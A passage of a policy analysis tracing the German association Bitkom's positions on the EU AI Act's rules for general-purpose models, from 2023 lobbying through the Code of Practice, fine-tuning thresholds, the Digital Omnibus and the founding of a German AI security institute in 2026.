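| Risk assessment and evaluation | Delete Parliament's duties for all foundation models | Required only for models with systemic risk | Mostly granted |
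| Tiers based on computing power | No tiers | Extra duties, presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | Refused |
| Codes | As many requirements as possible in a code | Codes of practice spell out duties that the law imposes | Partly granted |
| Open source | Fewer requirements than for commercial providers | Exemption from two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Largely granted |
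| Copyright | Nothing in the Act | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Refused |
| Information for downstream companies | Documentation and instructions from the provider | Providers must supply information on abilities and limits | Granted |

Bitkom lost the argument of principle but did better on the content of the duties. Most developers avoided the broad risk assessments that Parliament had wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted GPT-4 as the only system then above the computing threshold.

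In Bitkom's first reaction, on 9 December 2023, its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the deal on the AI Act a "political showcase success" at the expense of business and society (Bitkom, 2023, English version). He objected that the Act now regulated general-purpose models as a technology, regardless of how they were used. In the German original, Bitkom (2023) welcomed the codes of practice in principle but complained that they covered only a small part of the requirements and that most were fixed rigidly in the law. The law does set the duties, but the code fills in much of the detail.

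Others in the industry were more content with the deal. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) welcomed it a day later in *EU AI Act* (2023) as a step towards legal certainty. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, said that the current version was "fine", and Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral AI called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", as Corporate Europe Observatory reported. Germany and France had justified their stance partly by the need to build up European developers, but two of the best known found the result acceptable.

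### The votes of 2024

The German government hesitated for several weeks before accepting the deal. On 26 January 2024 the KI Bundesverband (2024) said it was surprised by the hesitation and warned that failure of the Act could cause months of uncertainty. The government settled its position four days later, and Bitkom (2024) then said that Germany's expected approval could improve legal certainty, depending on how authorities applied the rules.

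Bitkom was harsher on 2 February, the day the member states' ambassadors voted on the text. In Bitkom's *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), Susanne Dehmel said that the Act in its current form would hardly bring more legal certainty. In the same release, Bitkom criticised the "rigid and far-reaching requirements" for general-purpose models as needlessly departing from the risk-based approach. It added that the negotiators had made too little use of mandatory self-regulation and had missed the chance to link the Act to the G7's code of conduct for AI.

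By the time Parliament voted on 13 March 2024, Bitkom had turned to how the EU would apply the rules for models. It asked the new AI Office to keep them practical and low in bureaucracy (Bitkom, *Beim AI Act sind noch viele Fragen offen*, 2024). It repeated the request when the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and Wintergerst urged the Commission to set up the office quickly because the duties for models would start to apply in mid-2025 (Bitkom, *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde*, 2024).

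### Who influenced the German position

The public record shows that Bitkom and the German government agreed, but not that Bitkom influenced the government. On codes of conduct, the government's support appears in the record before Bitkom's. Bitkom did not propose such codes in its October position paper or its joint letter with its French counterpart, and it endorsed the idea five days after the three governments circulated it.

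Bitkom and the German government used very similar wording in late 2023, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom, because others had already made the same argument. In October, Bitkom wanted to regulate concrete applications "because this is where the risks materialize", and the government gave almost the same reason later that month. Germany, France and Italy wrote in November that "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". Microsoft had asked the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT. In September, 15 associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, also called for rules on high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology.

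The timing doesn't show whether Bitkom influenced the government. Bitkom published its detailed objections to Parliament's text in July, six weeks before the government's August answer. The government may have read them, but it had already backed the Council's approach in 2022. By October, Bitkom was welcoming a position the government had already taken.

The evidence of access is much stronger for Aleph Alpha. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August, Andrulis attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. In France, Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs, helped Mistral, and company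 representatives dined with Macron. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two startups "tipped the scales".

That is plausible, and France's early opposition to strict rules for models makes Mistral's part especially important. But meetings and matching arguments do not prove what changed a minister's mind, and the observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. It also calls the three governments' front largely successful, although they failed to prevent statutory duties and tiers. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) noted that the deal's rules differed in some ways from what the German government had wanted.

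American companies also lobbied heavily, but they disagreed with each other. On 13 October Microsoft suggested rules for only the most capable models. A few days later Google urged negotiators to reject the tier for such models, comparing it to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. Bitkom also rejected tiers, which put it closer to Google than to Microsoft and is evidence against the idea that it simply repeated Microsoft's position.

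The German lobby register (Lobbyregister) adds little about the negotiations, for Bitkom or anyone else, because its detailed entries begin only in 2024. Aleph Alpha's entry, filed in June 2024, concerns how Germany should implement the finished Act. KIRA, a German centre on the risks of AI, reports in *AI Act* (2024) that it lobbied for the opposite cause, bringing general-purpose AI into the law, but this is not evidence that its lobbying had an effect.

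## Bitkom on the Code of Practice and on amending the Act

Once the Act was in force, Bitkom could no longer keep general-purpose models out of it. It turned to questions the law leaves open, such as what the Code of Practice would require of developers and when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself. It also changed its position on the most capable models. In 2023 it had rejected a separate tier of rules for them, but by mid-2025 it was proposing a better way to identify them.

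### How the experts wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote the Code in about nine months and published three drafts for comment. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties contributed suggestions.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a form for developers to document their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Copyright chapter covers the collection of training data from the web and requires a contact point for complaints from rights holders. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

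According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Signing helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Criticism from both sides

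Bitkom's Lobbyregister entry of October 2024 lists the Code as a lobbying aim but does not specify the changes Bitkom wanted. In April 2025, Bitkom signed *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), a joint letter on the Code's third draft. The published copy lists fifteen associations, including Bitkom's French counterpart Numeum, although Agence Europe reported twelve in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

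The associations called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient". They objected to its heavy requirements and reporting duties, which they thought contradicted the Commission's plans to simplify EU rules. They also wanted clarity for companies that fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further for their own purposes. But they did not name any measures for the chairs to cut, so it is hard to tell from the letter whether the final Code gave them what they wanted.

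The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all GPAI providers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models. Others thought it too weak. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The main concerns of the European consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), were significant shortcomings in the draft's approach to transparency and its classification of systemic risks.

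In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters said that the chairs had watered down the list of risks, severely restricted external audits and dropped regular reassessments. He thought the draft mostly codified what large American companies already did. But he shared Bitkom's concern that small firms could not tell when fine-tuning would make them fully liable as providers, and he called for thresholds to settle this.

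When the final Code came out on 10 July 2025, Bitkom (2025) saw it as a chance to create legal certainty. It said the Code was simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the Act, and praised its focus on safety results over prescribed methods. The Safety and Security chapter had ten commitments, down from 16, though merging commitments does not necessarily reduce the work.

Bitkom still wanted changes. It objected to a stricter duty of "open-ended risk identification", to vaguely defined risks to fundamental rights and society, and to new paperwork when rights holders complain.

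The first two objections seem to concern the same part of the Code that had worried the members of Parliament. The members had criticised it as voluntary, but the final version made it at least partly compulsory by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when listing possible risks. Bitkom now criticised that part as too strict.

### How open-ended risk identification works

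According to Bitkom, the duty means that companies must continuously search for any conceivable risk that a model could cause. The procedure that Samwald and colleagues set out is narrower:

1. The provider lists risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic. It considers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and draws on research, incident reports and information about similar models.
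2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain.
3. It keeps the risks that it finds to be systemic and adds four that every provider must assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
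4. For each risk on the resulting list, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
5. It decides, with a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them before it goes ahead.

The provider must complete the whole process before placing the model on the market, and repeat it when certain conditions are met. In between, it runs lighter tests and monitors the model. Bitkom is right that the work is ongoing, but the second step limits how many conceivable risks need a full assessment.

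Public mental health is one of the Code's examples. Suppose a developer suspects that its new chatbot model could make many people emotionally dependent on it. The developer lists this risk and asks whether it comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. If much weaker models have the same effect, the developer can probably drop the risk. If the risk comes from the new model being unusually persuasive, the developer may have to assess it, even if there is no standard test for emotional dependence.

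### Should developers look for risks that nobody can measure?

Bitkom's main worry was legal uncertainty. Susanne Dehmel said there were hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing many of the risks to rights and society. Without such methods, a developer can't easily know when it has searched enough. If something later goes wrong, a regulator that can impose fines may decide the developer should have foreseen it. Developers might protect themselves by writing long reports about remote dangers and do less work on dangers they can test for.

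The main argument for searching anyway is precaution. Samwald and colleagues consider precaution particularly important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A fixed list would cover only the dangers that experts knew about in July 2025, and new models can have abilities that their developers did not expect. Before release, the developer may also be the only one able to look for these abilities. People are also unlikely to develop a test for a danger that nobody has identified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's approach to identifying risks as structured and thought the Code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

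The Code makes some allowance for the lack of methods. A provider may express its estimate as a simple rating, such as "moderate". For risks other than the four compulsory ones, it may also use other criteria if measurable capability levels are unsuitable. This makes the assessment easier but doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the AI Office could still disagree with the rating.

Bitkom therefore has a stronger case against having to declare such a risk acceptable than against having to look for it. Writing down a suspected danger and the reasons for dropping it takes a large developer little effort. The AI Office could reduce the remaining uncertainty by explaining what counts as a sufficient search, and the chairs asked it to provide continuing guidance. But more detailed guidance on methods would take away some of the freedom Bitkom had praised.

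Bitkom also warned of legal uncertainty, particularly for European providers. The chairs' three examples of covered models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the computing threshold within a few years, so more European companies could be affected later.

### The requests of June 2025

Bitkom proposed changes to the Act in *AI Act Simplification*, published a few weeks before the Code appeared. Most of the paper concerns high-risk systems, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) dealt with several of the same questions in its guidelines that July, and its *General FAQ* explains how it planned to enforce the rules. The table compares Bitkom's main requests on models with the Commission's approach.

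| Bitkom's request | The Commission's approach | Result for Bitkom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the change is substantial and creates a new general-purpose model | A high computing threshold, in guidelines that are not legally binding | Largely granted, but not in the law |
| Review the threshold for GPAI models every year and the one for systemic risk every six months | Power to change the systemic-risk threshold when necessary, with no fixed interval | Not granted |
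| Add capability tests to the computing threshold, or replace it with them, once the tests are reliable | Power to add benchmarks; the presumption at 10^25 operations remains | Open |
| Give signatories more time after 2 August 2025 to implement the Code | A year in which the AI Office treats signatories with gaps as acting in good faith | Granted in substance |
| Let open-source licences with responsible-use clauses keep their exemption | Allowed if the restrictions are proportionate and serve safety | Largely granted |

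Bitkom also wanted to delete Article 92(3), arguing that authorities could not adequately protect companies' source code. But that paragraph lets the Commission request access to the model it is evaluating, as well as its source code. Deleting the paragraph would have weakened the Commission's ability to check a developer's own test results.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Bitkom feared that companies would avoid building on general-purpose models if adapting one could make them subject to the developer's obligations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

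Suppose a small firm adapts a model to sort job applications. The model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- Threshold, at one third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
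- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

The firm's training is 5,000 times below the threshold. The firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it, a third of the amount used in the original training. It therefore does not become a provider of the model, but its recruitment tool still has to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

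If the firm doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, this is 63 times lower, and the firm would reach it by training on about 79 billion tokens. The firm is still well below that, but a company doing much more training could become a provider merely because the developer kept the figure secret. Bitkom therefore had good reason to insist that developers inform downstream companies.

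A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission's test is still broader than Bitkom's. A company that heavily retrained a model into a narrowly specialized one would not be a GPAI provider under Bitkom's proposal, but might be under the guidelines. The Commission also said its approach might change as companies use more computing power for modifications. Bitkom had wanted the rule in the Act itself, where it would have been harder to change.

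### From rejecting tiers to testing capabilities

In June 2025, Bitkom still doubted that computing power was a lasting measure, but unlike in 2023 it did not oppose extra duties for the most capable models. It suggested directly assessing capabilities linked to systemic risk, for example in CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

A developer can test a model for these properties before it has any customers. Bitkom's proposal therefore departs from its earlier claim that nobody can properly assess risk without knowing the purpose. The paper does not explain the change. One reason may be that the Act was already in force, so improving the upper tier was more realistic than abolishing it.

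The proposal also has merit as policy. Models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do, and better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. According to the Future of Life Institute page, the Code's chairs similarly recommended that the Commission update the threshold and explore measures based on capabilities.

Capability tests can underestimate a model if the developer runs them badly, whereas computing power is easier to calculate in advance. Bitkom allowed for this by making the switch to capability tests depend on progress in evaluation science.

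### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly concerned high-risk systems. Bitkom responded in February 2026 with its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper*. In the chapter on the AI Act, Bitkom asked for the law to state that a company does not become a provider merely by sharing a model within its own corporate group. It did not repeat its requests on fine-tuning, thresholds or capability tests, and it proposed no change to the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

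Bitkom welcomed stronger enforcement powers for the Commission, including having the AI Office centrally supervise AI systems built on GPAI models. It also wanted the AI Office to mediate within three months when national authorities interpreted the Act differently, and companies to have the right to bring such disputes to it. Bitkom's support for a stronger EU supervisor is compatible with its earlier opposition to EU rules for models, because a company that sells across Europe may prefer one authority to many, however strict it thinks the rules are.

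Negotiators reached a deal on the Omnibus the night before 7 May 2026. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the delay of the high-risk rules and a solution for machinery that avoided duplicate checks. It had also wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment, and more time for deployers of generative AI to meet the transparency rules, but got neither. Its statement did not mention the duties on general-purpose models.

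### Enforcement and a German AI security institute

On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could now restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bitkom appears to have made no public statement on these powers or on the Commission's dealings with the two companies. On 30 November, Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy for AI in industry and asked for concrete steps to carry it out.

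In its June 2026 position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, Bitkom called for a German institute to test advanced models, study safety measures and report to ministries. It warned that the German government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what these models could do, and cited the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to act. Bitkom asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, to be released only as the institute recruited top experts.

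The paper is stronger evidence than Bitkom's proposals for the Act that its thinking had changed, because no existing law forced Bitkom to accept such an institute. Bitkom wanted the institute to focus on offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation, which closely match the four risks that every provider must assess under the Code. It did not want the institute to regulate, or to deal with AI ethics or the protection of workers, consumers and data, which it considered the job of other bodies. In 2025 and 2026, Bitkom was more willing to accept work on security risks than on risks to rights.

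Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up the institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision and repeated its conditions on funding, staff and mandate. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, but not in the form Bitkom had proposed, which was a state-owned company that could act like a startup, with one ministry clearly in charge. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly (why.berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026). In the first phase, two existing authorities, the cybersecurity agency BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, form its "virtual" core (Fame Systems, *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks*, 2026).

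Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* points to an important gap in the plans, which do not cover what should happen when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk. Under Bitkom's proposal, the researchers could not give developers orders, but they would work closely with the AI Office. Bitkom argued that strong research would persuade developers to voluntarily give the institute access to unreleased models, as they do in Britain. If a developer refused, the institute would have to rely on what it could learn after the model's release.
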